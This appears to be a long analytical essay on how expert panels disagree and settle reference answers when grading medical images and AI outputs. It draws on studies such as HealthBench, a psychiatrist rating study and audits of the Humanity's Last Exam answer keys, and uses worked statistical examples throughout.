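Voting worked worst on atypia. A single pathologist differed from the reference panel on 52 percent of these readings, and the figure stayed above 34 percent under every rule. This is because a vote helps only when most experts would give the reference answer on their own. Suppose three physicians independently grade a reply as pass or fail. If 20 percent of physicians would grade it wrongly, the majority will be wrong 10.4 percent of the time. If 60 percent would grade it wrongly, the majority will be wrong 64.8 percent of the time, which is worse than relying on one physician.

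Discussion gives a minority the chance to point to what the others missed. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, studied retinal photographs of people with diabetes. Doctors grading them must notice fine details such as microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Most researchers already accepted that discussion until full consensus gives the best reference standard, but few had compared it with other methods. According to Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Krause and colleagues found that discussion did better than majority vote on recall, the share of real disease that graders catch. That makes sense for small abnormalities, because if only one of three graders notices a microaneurysm, she would lose a vote but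 could show the others where it is in a discussion.

Such comparisons need an independent standard, because using the panel's own answer would automatically favor discussion. Schaekermann and colleagues cite an experiment by Ryan Drapeau and others in which crowd workers labeled relations between words in a text. Exchanging written arguments brought the workers' answers closer to a known answer key than combining their labels statistically did. A later study found a further gain when workers could argue in real time. Neither study used experts, so the gain may not be the same size for physicians.

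Giving a panel better evidence may help more than adding members. *Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates when using expert panels* (2025) simulated experts who judged from four imperfect tests how likely each patient was to have a disease. On average, panels of ten produced estimates of a new test's accuracy that were as biased as those from panels of two, while more accurate tests reduced the bias. In one scenario, ten experts relied on four tests with 70 percent sensitivity and specificity, and a new test that caught 75 percent of cases seemed to catch only 59 percent. The simulated experts all saw the same results, so misleading results misled the whole panel. They also never talked to one another, so the simulation cannot show what discussion would have added. Still, a developer may well gain more by giving three physicians the patient's history and a drug reference than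 by hiring seven more physicians.

### What the reasons reveal

Experts who discuss a case have to give reasons, and the reasons often show why their first judgments differed. Allison, Reisch and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding diagnostic variability in breast pathology*, analyzed transcripts from the panel of three pathologists who settled the reference diagnoses for the American breast study. The transcripts cover 16 hours of discussion about 201 cases, or about five minutes per case. Allison and colleagues traced the differences to three sources:

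- The pathologists had different opinions about whether a case met the criteria for a diagnosis. This was most common with atypia.
- The study had put a diagnosis in the wrong category. The pathologists had described what they saw in free text, and in some cases the coding created a disagreement that did not exist.
- The specimen was poor, with too little tissue, a badly prepared slide or an artifact, meaning a mark that the preparation itself had caused.

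Each source needs a different remedy. The researchers fixed the coding problem by replacing free text with a standard electronic form. An AI developer working with scores derived from physicians' comments should check for the same problem before concluding that the physicians disagree. Better specimens would remove some of the other differences. The differences over criteria are harder to classify, because they could reflect differences in either the physicians' thresholds or their skill.

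Schaekermann and colleagues studied which disagreements survive discussion. They had 36 experts classify sleep recordings into five stages, such as wakefulness and dreaming sleep. Two independent experts typically agree on this task about 83 percent of the time. The experts then adjudicated 4,543 cases through a website, where they could contest one another's answers in rounds. Each expert had to say which rule in the official guidelines supported the answer and what in the recording satisfied that rule.

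The experts' backgrounds, the quality and display of the recording, and the clarity of the guidelines affected both which cases the experts first disputed and which disputes they could resolve, but in different ways. A dispute can therefore survive discussion for reasons other than values or professional philosophy. For example, if a recording is too noisy to show what happened, two competent experts can each defend an answer indefinitely, and they need a better recording to resolve the dispute.

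In a trial session, three sleep technologists sometimes settled a dispute without arguing, as soon as someone changed the scale of the display, because they had been looking at the same data in different ways. AI developers should likewise check that overseers see replies in the same format, since an overseer who reads on a phone may miss a warning at the bottom of a long answer.

An annotator's written reason can reveal a mistake that isn't visible from the label alone. In the sentence-labeling study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, one pair of sentences was about Jesuits in Asia. The first stated that they made little effort to convert local people, and the second that their presence helped to convert them. One annotator decided that the first implied the second, explaining that both suggested "the speaker does not understand", which has nothing to do with Jesuits. All four annotators later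 rejected this explanation, including the one who wrote it. A developer who saw only the label might have taken it for an unusual but sincere reading.

Annotators often disagreed with the writer of an explanation about whether to accept it. For the label "neutral", which means that the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second, a majority of the other annotators rejected 118 explanations, but the writers stood by 92 of them. Because Weber-Genzel and colleagues let the writers decide, most of those disputes count as legitimate variation. If the other annotators had decided, agreement would have been 0.69 instead of 0.50. How much legitimate disagreement the data seem to contain therefore depends on who decides. A developer can avoid relying on either rule alone by having someone new review the cases where the writer and the other annotators disagree.

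Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether other annotators' judgments could identify the labels that the original annotators would withdraw. They ranked 878 labels by how many other annotators approved the explanations given for them. The original annotators had withdrawn 47 of the 100 lowest-ranked labels, compared with about 15 in a random 100. Ranking labels by how many annotators had chosen them put 42 withdrawn labels in the bottom 100, so judging the written reasons added only a little in this test. Ranking them by ratings of the same explanations from GPT-4, a 2023 model, put 46 there. With each method, the original annotators still stood by more than half of the bottom 100, so deleting such labels automatically would remove many that they could defend.

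A panel could use experts' stated reasons to sort disputes over a chatbot's reply. For example, a parent asks how much liquid ibuprofen to give a toddler with a fever, and one physician passes the chatbot's reply while another fails it.

| Why the second physician failed the reply | What the panel does | What happens to the grade |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks it never gives a daily maximum, but it does | Shows her the line | She withdraws it as an error |
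| She thinks the dose is too high for the child's weight | Checks a dosing reference | Whoever was wrong changes their grade |
| She worries that the child is dehydrated, which makes ibuprofen riskier | Adds the missing fact to the case | Both physicians grade the new version |
| She thought "safe" included saying when to see a doctor | Rewrites the rubric | Both physicians grade the reply again |
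| She thinks a chatbot should never give parents doses | Asks each physician to answer the other's best argument | Both grades stand if neither is persuaded and the rubric is silent |

Physicians should write their reasons when they first grade a reply. Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected explanations along with the labels because reasons given later may not be the ones that led to the judgment. Even then, a physician may not know exactly what influenced her. She might write a sensible reason for a grade she would reverse the next day, so repeat readings are still needed to test whether she holds a view firmly.

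Recorded discussions can also help train new overseers. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020) reports an experiment with ten non-specialist eye care professionals. Those who read the experts' discussions of difficult cases understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis better than those who learned only which of their answers were wrong.

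### The mistakes that no panel sees

Staged and tiebreaker panels review only the cases on which the first readers disagree. This saves time but leaves every shared mistake uncorrected. Suppose two graders judge 1,000 outputs as safe or unsafe, and each is wrong about 100 of them. In the first column below, their errors are independent, and in the second, they share half of their errors.

| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
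|---|---|---|
| Both graders are right | 810 | 850 |
| They disagree, so the panel reviews the output | 180 | 100 |
| Both graders are wrong, so nobody reviews it | 10 | 50 |
| Agreement between graders | 82% | 90% |

Even a perfect panel would leave 10 wrong labels in the first case and 50 in the second. The graders in the second case agree more often and give the panel less work, so a developer who looked only at the agreement rate would think the second set of labels was better.

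More generally, if each grader's error rate is e and a share s of each grader's errors are shared, then

share of outputs in dispute = 2e(1 − s)

share with an undetected error = es

The rate of dispute does not determine the number of undetected errors. Suppose two graders disagree on 10 percent of outputs. If each is wrong 10 percent of the time and they share half their errors, both are wrong on 50 of every 1,000 outputs, and those errors go undetected. If each is wrong 5.3 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only about three.

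The developer can find out whether the graders share errors by sending the panel a random sample of the outputs on which they agreed, mixed with the disputed ones so the panel doesn't know which are which. In a sample of 200, the panel should find about 11 errors if half of the graders' errors are shared, but only two or three if the errors are independent. The panel members should have different training from the graders, or they may repeat the graders' mistakes.

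Reviewing only disputes also distorts an AI system's score. Suppose the second grader in the right-hand column is an AI judge that is correct on 90 percent of outputs. Before any review, it agrees with the physician on 900 outputs and scores 90 percent, which happens to be its true accuracy. A perfect panel then reviews the 100 disputes and sides with the AI judge in 50 of them, raising its score to 95 percent. The new score is too high because the panel never reviews the 50 outputs that the AI judge and the physician both got wrong, so these still count as correct.

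Kellerhuis and colleagues found that some of the studies they reviewed dropped disputed cases. They strongly advise against this, because removing the hardest cases makes a test look more accurate.

### Consensus without agreement

A panel can reach a consensus for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Allison and colleagues report that the three breast pathologists eventually agreed on a diagnosis in every case. But pathologists who later read atypia slides twice often gave a different diagnosis the second time, which suggests that the slide did not always settle the diagnosis. The panel may therefore have agreed partly because it was required to.

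Rank and personality can also influence the result. Before building their website, Schaekermann and colleagues recorded 106 minutes of in-person discussion among the three sleep technologists. The technologists sometimes joked about one another's grading styles, and the discussion sometimes favored whoever was most dominant or seemed most expert, so the website hid the experts' identities and backgrounds. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* notes similar concerns about vocal leaders, and about members who look mainly for evidence that supports their first impression.

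Jafari and colleagues make a more fundamental objection. They doubt that adjudication could have settled the differences among their three psychiatrists, who had rated AI replies about mental health. Adjudication assumes that there is a correct answer, but as one of the psychiatrists put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." Their ratings differed because they had different views about good care, so agreement would have required someone to abandon a clinical philosophy. The psychiatrists had already spent 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practice examples, and Jafari and colleagues argue that with more discussion, the ratings might have measured conformity to the group instead of each psychiatrist's professional judgment.

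This is a strong argument against forcing a panel to agree about what makes a reply good, but a weaker one against holding a panel at all. Jafari and colleagues did not have the psychiatrists meet to review the replies they rated differently, so nobody knows how many ratings the psychiatrists would have withdrawn. In interviews, one psychiatrist said she gave a high mark for boundaries only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if it did not claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. A panel could have drawn out the same explanation and recorded both standards without requiring the psychiatrists to agree on one.

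Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring agreement on each criterion and still combining ratings in the usual way where agreement is high enough. Where it is not, they would ask experts to state their clinical approach before they start and label each rating with it. Stating the approach in advance gives experts less opportunity to invent a principle to defend a careless rating. But it does not show that a particular rating follows from the approach, since a psychiatrist who puts safety first can still overlook a dangerous sentence.

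The simplest way for developers to reduce the risk of false consensus is to keep every expert's first rating, along with the final answer and the reasons for any change. Suppose a senior and a junior physician differ on 100 replies, and the junior gives way on 80. The junior could be deferring, or the senior could be right more often. Including some replies with known answers would help distinguish the two, because a junior physician who gives up correct answers on those is probably deferring.

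A panel can also have the option of calling a case contested, meaning that competent experts remain divided after seeing the same evidence and one another's reasons. Members should write down the best reason on each side, so that they don't use the label just to avoid a difficult discussion. The developer should keep contested cases in the results and report them separately. Suppose an AI judge matches the reference on 95 percent of 900 settled replies, and the physicians are evenly divided over the other 100. Reporting only the 95 percent would hide that one reply in ten has no settled answer.

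The most direct way to test a panel is to give the same cases to a second panel. In *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of tests for an ear condition, researchers divided six experts into two panels of three and sent 20 of its patients to both. The panels should usually agree if they find their answers in the evidence, and will differ more if each mainly negotiates its own compromise.

The breast simulation provides a baseline for this test. Two individual pathologists agreed on 70.4 percent of readings, and two sets of pathologists who settled their differences by vote agreed on 79.3 percent. Combining readings raised agreement by about nine percentage points without any discussion. To show that discussion makes answers more consistent, a developer would have to find that two panels that discuss cases agree more often than two panels that vote on the same material. Twenty cases are too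 few to show this, because if two panels agreed on 16 of 20, the true rate could be from about 56 to 94 percent. The developer would need about 200 shared cases, as with the test of repeat grades.

Two panels can still make the same mistake, so it helps to vary the members' backgrounds and see whether the conclusions about the AI system change. Olayinka cites a breast pathology study in which an AI system's measured accuracy depended heavily on who sat on the reference panel.

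### Tie-breakers and larger groups in AI evaluation

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) used two sets of panels, the second to check the first. It tested ten AI models from 2025 on patient records from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Panels of two specialists set the reference diagnoses for 300 patients. The specialists reviewed each case alone, then agreed on a diagnosis together, and only then assessed the ward's diagnosis and one from an AI model. A jury of three AI models later compared the diagnoses from the ten models and the ward with the panels' diagnoses and scored them from 1 to 5.

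The researchers then selected the 20 cases on which the models had scored worst against the panels and sent them to tie-breaker panels of the most senior specialists. Measured against the senior panels' diagnoses, nine of the ten models scored higher than the original panels. The models averaged 2.93 and the panels 2.57. For the two best models, the estimated probability of outperforming the panels on these cases was above 97 percent. Bassett and colleagues conclude that a meaningful share of the models' apparent failures may have been errors by the panels.

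That is plausible, but the design favors the models. Any mistakes by the original panels would be most concentrated in these 20 cases, so Bassett and colleagues caution that the comparison is only indicative. The senior panels could also see both the models' and the original panels' diagnoses, so a persuasive AI answer may have influenced the new reference. They reviewed no cases on which the models and the original panels agreed, so any mistakes the models and original panels shared went uncorrected. A fairer test would have the senior specialists make their own diagnosis first, then compare the two earlier ones without knowing which came from an AI model. It would also include a random sample of the other 280 cases.

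Bassett and colleagues also had separate human panels rescore 30 of the AI diagnoses that the original panels had scored. The two sets of diagnosis scores had a rank correlation of only 0.40, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The AI jury's correlation with the original panels was 0.68. The rescoring panels saw only the reference answer and the AI model's answer, not the patient's records, which may explain some of the difference between the human panels. But the AI jury didn't have the records either. It had apparently learned to match the original panels' standards better than other specialists did, which is an advantage only when the original panels are right, and 30 cases give only a rough estimate.

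*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI turns experts' standards into automated judges. Experts grade a set of AI outputs, and a senior expert settles the disputed grades. If experts keep disagreeing about one standard, the company revises its wording. When a dispute seems to reflect a deep difference between reasonable experts ("reasonable pluralism") rather than a mistake, the company asks a larger group to decide under the same guidelines. If that group cannot agree, the majority decides.

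Unlike many developers, this procedure treats ambiguous wording and deep disagreement as separate problems, but it still gives both the same kind of label in the end. Suppose 60 percent of qualified experts think a news summary is neutral and 40 percent do not. The majority of a random group of three will call it neutral about 65 percent of the time, and the majority of a group of nine about 73 percent of the time. The larger group identifies the more popular view more reliably, but its verdict gives no reason to think that the other 40 percent are mistaken. An automated judge trained only on the final label cannot learn that experts disagreed.

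Goldfarb and colleagues tested the method on AI answers about the news. Two experts who applied the standard for neutrality agreed at 0.72, where 1 is perfect, and the automated judge scored 0.86 out of 1 against the experts' consensus. These figures show that people and software can apply the standard fairly consistently, but they don't measure how often the consensus overrode a defensible minority view. A developer who adopts the procedure could record the larger group's vote next to the final label and have the automated judge flag outputs that resemble ones that divided the experts.

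## Experts grading AI output

Most of the evidence so far comes from slides, scans and patients, but researchers have also studied experts who grade AI output directly. The two most detailed of these studies seem to contradict each other. In one, a reply's grade hardly depended on which physician gave it, while in the other, the grade sometimes depended more on the psychiatrist than on the reply.

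### What divided the HealthBench physicians

In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI replies in health conversations, physicians judge whether a reply meets a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 of these judgments, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77 percent of the time, and they disagreed with each other on 22.5 percent of cases.

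Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the sources of the variation by fitting a model in which each physician and each criterion has its own tendency toward a grade of "met".

| Source of variation in the grades | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician's share of the variance is level noise, meaning differences in average leniency. This variance is 0.0043, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.066, so a physician one standard deviation more lenient than average marks a criterion as met about 7 percentage points more often. Ignoring the votes of seven outlying physicians reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points.

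The criterion's share means that replies meet some criteria more often than others, not that physicians disagree more about some criteria than others. The criterion explained only 3.6 to 6.9 percent of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

Borgohain and Mariathas overstate the disagreement by treating the remaining 81.8 percent as pattern noise and occasion noise. Their model has no term for the individual reply, so the remainder also includes real differences between replies that the physicians agreed about. The disagreement rate helps separate the two. With yes-or-no grades, the variance within a case is half the chance that two graders differ. That chance is 22 percent, so the variance within cases is 0.11, or about 61 percent of the total of 0.18. The other 39 percent reflects differences between criteria and between replies that the physicians agreed about. On this estimate,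 average leniency still accounts for only about 4 percent of the disagreement.

Missing information mattered more. Physicians had separately classified some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

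Graders split 28% of the time when information was missing and 13.2% of the time when nothing was uncertain, an odds ratio of 2.55. Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect on splits (odds ratio 1.01).

These categories explain only 3.4 percent of the variation in disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas infer that most disagreement would remain even if the conversations were better written. But that figure measures how well the categories predict which cases split physicians, not how many splits a developer could prevent. If physicians had split on cases with missing information only as often as on clear ones, the total of 1,640 splits would have fallen by about 510, or 31 percent. This estimate assumes that the missing information caused the extra disagreement. Vague questions may also be harder in other ways, so a developer should test the assumption by adding the patient's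 age and history to a random half of a batch.

Medical uncertainty made no difference, possibly because physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a reply should admit the uncertainty. They disagreed about whether a reply hedged appropriately in only 19 percent of cases, compared with 26 percent for emergency referrals and 30 percent for whether the reply sought enough context. The lack of a difference therefore doesn't show that physicians agree about uncertain medicine.

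Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict which cases would divide physicians. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, simple features such as the length of the reply scored 0.58, and a numerical summary of the full text scored 0.49. Developers can't yet rely on such software to decide which grades need a second physician. Asking graders which of their grades they are unsure of may work better, since the pathologists in the American breast study often knew which of their readings were doubtful.

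The data have two serious limits. First, 94.1 percent of the cases had exactly two physician graders, so most splits are one against one and don't show which physician holds the unusual view. Second, no physician graded the same case twice, so occasion noise can't be measured directly. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that it could make up 20 to 40 percent of the unexplained variation, but they base this on pathologists rereading slides of atypia, a very different task.

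### Three psychiatrists, three standards

Jafari and colleagues collected 360 replies to invented messages about mental health, 90 from each of four AI models. The messages varied in severity and in how directly the user described the problem. Three psychiatrists scored every reply on eight five-point scales without knowing which model had written it.

The table shows the intraclass correlation for each scale, first for one psychiatrist's score and then for the average of all three. Researchers often call values below 0.40 poor.

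| Scale | One psychiatrist | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 |

Low correlations can also arise because the replies are of similar quality, which is plausible for four popular models. The psychiatrists' average scores are better evidence of a real difference in standards. On the boundaries scale, which rates how clearly a reply explains an AI's limits, Psychiatrist A's scores averaged 3.82 and Psychiatrist C's averaged 2.13. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2.

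Jafari and colleagues' results suggest that psychiatrists agreed no better on the most dangerous subjects than on others, which is worrying. The researchers emphasize a stronger claim, that disagreement was worst on suicide and self-harm, where guidance for clinicians is relatively clear. The psychiatrists' scores differed from their average by 0.60 points on replies about suicidal thoughts, 0.57 on self-harm and 0.46 on ADHD. But disagreement was slightly greater on hallucinations than on suicide, and the gap between suicide and ADHD had a p-value of 0.02, which is weak evidence when ten kinds of risk allow 45 comparisons.

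In interviews, the psychiatrists described three approaches to their work:

- Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and did not penalize replies for missing a chance to do more. A's average across all the scales was 4.19.
- Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make someone close the chat. B's average was 3.76.
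- Psychiatrist C wanted replies to take account of the user's culture and stage of life, and to be explicit about what an AI cannot know. C's average was 3.64.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflected the experts' principles rather than measurement error. The case is strong for the boundaries scale, because C, the psychiatrist who required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, gave consistently low scores. This explanation can be tested, since Jafari and colleagues have released the replies and the ratings. If C's few higher scores went to replies containing the reminder, C was applying a rule. Any reply that contained the reminder and still got a 2 would need another explanation, such as a mistake by C.

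The case is weaker for the other scales. The interviews took place after the grading, and the researchers searched them for explanations of patterns they had already found. "Safety first" explains A's high scores if most replies were harmless, but it would have explained low scores equally well. The paper also treats the harm scales inconsistently, first describing 5 as the best score on every scale, then taking C's harm averages of 4.7 and 4.8 as evidence that C saw more danger than the others. If 5 was the best score, C considered the replies nearly harmless, which contradicts the account of C as consistently strict.

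Some of the ratings also look like the result of shortcuts. B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, although a reply can be very warm without mentioning that it comes from an AI. B may have formed one overall impression and used it for both scales. The psychiatrists also barely distinguished the severity of possible harm from its likelihood, and those scores correlated at 0.91. Because nobody rated the same reply twice, the study cannot show how much of the disagreement came from settled views.

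### Why the two studies seem to clash

The studies found similar amounts of disagreement. About 39 percent of the variance in the HealthBench grades reflects differences on which two physicians agreed. The equivalent figure for the psychiatrists is 27 percent with all eight scales pooled. The studies appear to conflict on whether disagreement can be traced to particular people, and this apparent conflict has several possible explanations.

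Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that yes-or-no grades may hide differences between physicians. As evidence, they compare their 2.4 percent with a reliability of 0.43 for clinicians using rating scales. But the 2.4 percent measures how much a physician's leniency matters, while the 0.43 measures how well clinicians agree.

Converting the psychiatrists' boundary scores into passes and fails is a better test. If a pass requires at least a 3, psychiatrist A passes all 360 replies and psychiatrist C passes at most 28, so they disagree on at least 92 percent. If a pass requires only a 2, they agree on nearly all the replies. A yes-or-no format can therefore hide or exaggerate a difference in standards, depending on where the cutoff falls. The format alone doesn't explain why the physicians in HealthBench looked so similar.

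HealthBench's use of 186 physicians doesn't dilute the differences between them, because the variance measures how widely individuals are spread. But a group of three could be unusual by chance. If HealthBench physicians' leniency follows a bell curve, the strictest and most lenient of three chosen at random would differ by about 11 percentage points on average. With a pass mark of 3, psychiatrists A and C differ by at least 92 points on boundaries, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The selection of graders may explain the difference, because Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialties, theoretical orientations and patients. A larger panel would show whether many psychiatrists or almost none share C's standard.

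Disagreement varied little across the medical specialties in HealthBench. Physicians split on 21 percent of cases in family medicine, 24 percent in emergency medicine and 25 percent in ophthalmology, and none of the 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties was statistically significant. This gives little support to the idea that psychiatrists disagree more than other physicians because they have few laboratory tests to settle their differences. Among the psychiatrists, disagreement depended more on the scale than on the topic. The gap between A's and C's averages was about four times as large on the boundaries scale as on the scale where they were closest, while disagreement on the most divisive topic was only 1.3 times that on the least divisive.

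**What "physician identity" measures.** This explanation fits best. The 2.4 percent covers only a physician's average leniency across all criteria, so a physician who is strict about emergency referrals but lenient on everything else can look average. Averaging also shrinks the differences between the psychiatrists. A and C were 1.69 points apart on boundaries, but their averages over all eight scales were only 0.55 apart.

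Borgohain and Mariathas did check for this, though they mention it only among their limitations. When they let each physician have a separate standard for each criterion, the 15.8 percent of variance attributed to the criterion split in half, which suggests that about 8 percent of the variance comes from these separate standards. Together with average leniency, the physician's identity then accounts for about 10 percent of the variance, or a sixth of the disagreement, roughly four times the headline figure.

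That is still far less than on the psychiatrists' boundaries scale, where the difference between A's and C's averages accounts for about 60 percent or more of the variance in their scores. But that figure comes from the two most distant graders on the most divisive scale. On most questions, a developer should expect results closer to HealthBench's. A few questions, such as what an AI must disclose about itself, may divide experts into camps. Reporting each grader's pass rate on each criterion would reveal those questions, which a single average per grader would hide.

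The remaining five sixths or so of the HealthBench disagreement comes from physicians' reactions to individual replies or from occasion noise. The two studies cannot separate these two sources. An experiment could do so by having perhaps 20 psychiatrists grade the same 100 replies twice, several months apart, using both yes-or-no criteria and five-point scales.

### Experts outside medicine

Business experts differ in similar ways. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) used scores that nine experts had given to AI-written business proposals based on patents. Three were language-technology researchers and six worked in the IT industry. All nine scored the proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Lin and colleagues then tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduce each expert's scores.

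Without any information about the expert, the model matched the expert's score exactly between 2 and 34 percent of the time, depending on the expert. Training it on a few of an expert's own scores raised the range to 22 to 46 percent. These differences show how far each expert's scoring was from the model's usual scoring, which is not quite the same as how far the experts were from one another. For example, an expert who often gives the model's most common score will look easy to imitate.

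For one test, each expert completed a questionnaire describing their background, their criteria for each quality and their reasoning on some examples. Lin and colleagues inserted this information through model editing, which changes selected parts of a model directly. Compared with using the expert's background alone, adding the stated criteria made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one. When the reasoning was added as well, the model was still less accurate for seven experts than with background alone.

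Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts either relied on knowledge they could not put into words or rationalized their scores afterward, since they filled out the questionnaire after grading. Either explanation would be a problem for Jafari and colleagues' proposal that experts declare their approach before grading, because the declaration might not match what they do. But the method could also explain the result. Researchers designed model editing mainly to change facts, such as the capital of a country, and a small model may handle a page of criteria badly. A larger model that simply read the criteria might do better. Until someone tries that, the result is a reason to check experts' stated criteria against their scores, but not a reason to stop asking for the criteria.

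Averaged over experts and stages of editing, the model matched 33 to 36 percent of scores for technical validity, market size and specificity, but only 4 to 10 percent for competitive advantage, the need for the product and innovativeness. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the first three qualities depend on the proposal's text and the other three on outside knowledge or values. Market size doesn't fit this account, since a proposal's text seldom establishes how many people would buy the product. The 4 percent match for innovativeness is also lower than random guessing would achieve on any ordinary rating scale. The model's scores probably fell in a different part of the scale from the experts', which is a simpler problem than failing to capture their values.

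About three months later, the experts scored some proposals again. Of the scores, 37.5 percent stayed the same, 37.5 percent rose by a point and 25 percent fell by a point. This looks like substantial occasion noise, but Lin and colleagues do not report the number of scores. The percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so there could have been as few as eight. The result justifies a proper repeat test, but it is too little evidence to estimate how consistent business experts are.

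### When the disagreement was plain error

Each exam question is meant to have a single correct answer, whereas nobody can look up whether a proposal is innovative enough. When experts dispute an exam's answer key, much of the disagreement often turns out to be error.

The best-documented example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions for testing AI models. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote the questions, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes and accepted only questions that leading models failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then examined the questions, but the organizers did not expect them to verify every solution in full. An earlier paper on the project, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues,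 2025), reports that reviewers did not have to check a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose a benchmark receives 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong key, and models can solve 85 percent of the questions. Filtering out the questions that models answer correctly according to the key removes 85 percent of the 950 sound questions and leaves about 143. It keeps nearly all of the 50 flawed ones, because a model that answers correctly will not match a wrong key. The share of flawed questions rises from 5 to 26 percent. Similarly, a developer who examines only the cases where an AI model and an expert disagree will find the expert mistaken more often than in the expert's work as a whole.

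In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used its own software and human experts to audit the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes its finding that published research directly contradicted 29 percent of the answers, give or take 3.7 percentage points. The audit covered 321 questions, according to *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). The literature supported about half of the answers, and about a fifth depended on interpretation. Legitimate disagreement is most likely over the answers that depended on interpretation, which were fewer than the contradicted ones.

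The benchmark's organizers found lower rates. They had students from leading American universities solve samples of 200 questions, then passed the disputed ones between the students, the questions' original authors and the organizers until everyone agreed. Their final estimate of "expert disagreement" was 15.4 percent. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate was 25 percent when one dissenting expert counted as disagreement, but 18 percent after several reviewers and the author had given their views.

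The drop from 25 to 18 percent suggests that the review rejected more than a quarter of the single objections. In some cases a decades-old paper supported the answer, but only one reviewer knew of it. So when a lone reviewer disputes an answer key, either may be wrong. But the review may also have rejected too many objections. Question writers had a reason to defend their answers, since an accepted question earned them co-authorship of the paper and sometimes a prize of up to $5,000. FutureHouse also had an interest, because the audit advertised its software.

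*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts first reviewed each question, answer and solution, and several AI models attempted the question eight times. A second group of experts then decided whether to accept the question, and accepted 668 without changes. Two independent teams proposed repairs for the flawed questions, and experts settled on final versions of 1,143. The other 689 remained uncertain.

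Some of the 1,143 revised questions needed repairs only to the written solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, so the change in scores gives a better estimate of how many questions or answers were wrong. Correcting the questions raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 9.95 percentage points on the full set of text-only questions, and by 38.04 points on those with a changed question or answer. If its accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up 9.95/38.04, or 26 percent, of the set. The same calculation for six other models gives between 24 and 29 percent.

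| Audit | Questions covered | What counts as a problem | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Organizers | Biology, chemistry and health | One expert objects | 25% |
| Organizers | Biology, chemistry and health | The objection survives review | 18% |
| Organizers | Sample from all subjects | The objection survives review | 15.4% |
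| Zhai and colleagues | All text-only questions | Experts changed the question or answer | About 26% |

The definitions explain some of the spread. Zhai and colleagues' figure includes corrections to garbled notation, and FutureHouse's may include answers based on an author's unpublished experiments, which the literature could wrongly seem to contradict. However, wrong answers made up most of the faults in the answers that Zhai and colleagues repaired: 97 percent in biology and medicine, 89 percent in mathematics and 71 percent in chemistry.

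The corrected keys may favor AI models slightly. GPT-5.2 got about 40 percent of the unchanged questions right, but 52 percent of the corrected ones. The filter could explain this gap, because an easy question with a wrong key would have looked hard enough to include. But Zhai and colleagues also used models' answers as evidence when checking and repairing questions, so some new keys may repeat models' mistakes. Experts who had not seen any model's answer could test this by re-solving a sample of the corrected questions.

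Two of the corrections show how hard it can be to classify a dispute even in a technical subject. In a physics question, the original solution arrived at a negative value for an energy that has to be positive. That is an error by anyone's standard. A computer science question concerned a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the second model should accept the draft if both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because rounding on real computer chips makes the two calculations differ slightly. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which follows from the mathematics:

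acceptance rate = min(1, P(target) / P(draft)) = 1 when the two probabilities are equal

Zhai and colleagues classify the original answer as incorrect, but the person who wrote it may have been describing what happens on actual hardware, while the reviewers were describing the algorithm. If the question didn't specify which to describe, the problem is with the question, and the remedy is the same as for the chatbot user who didn't give his age.

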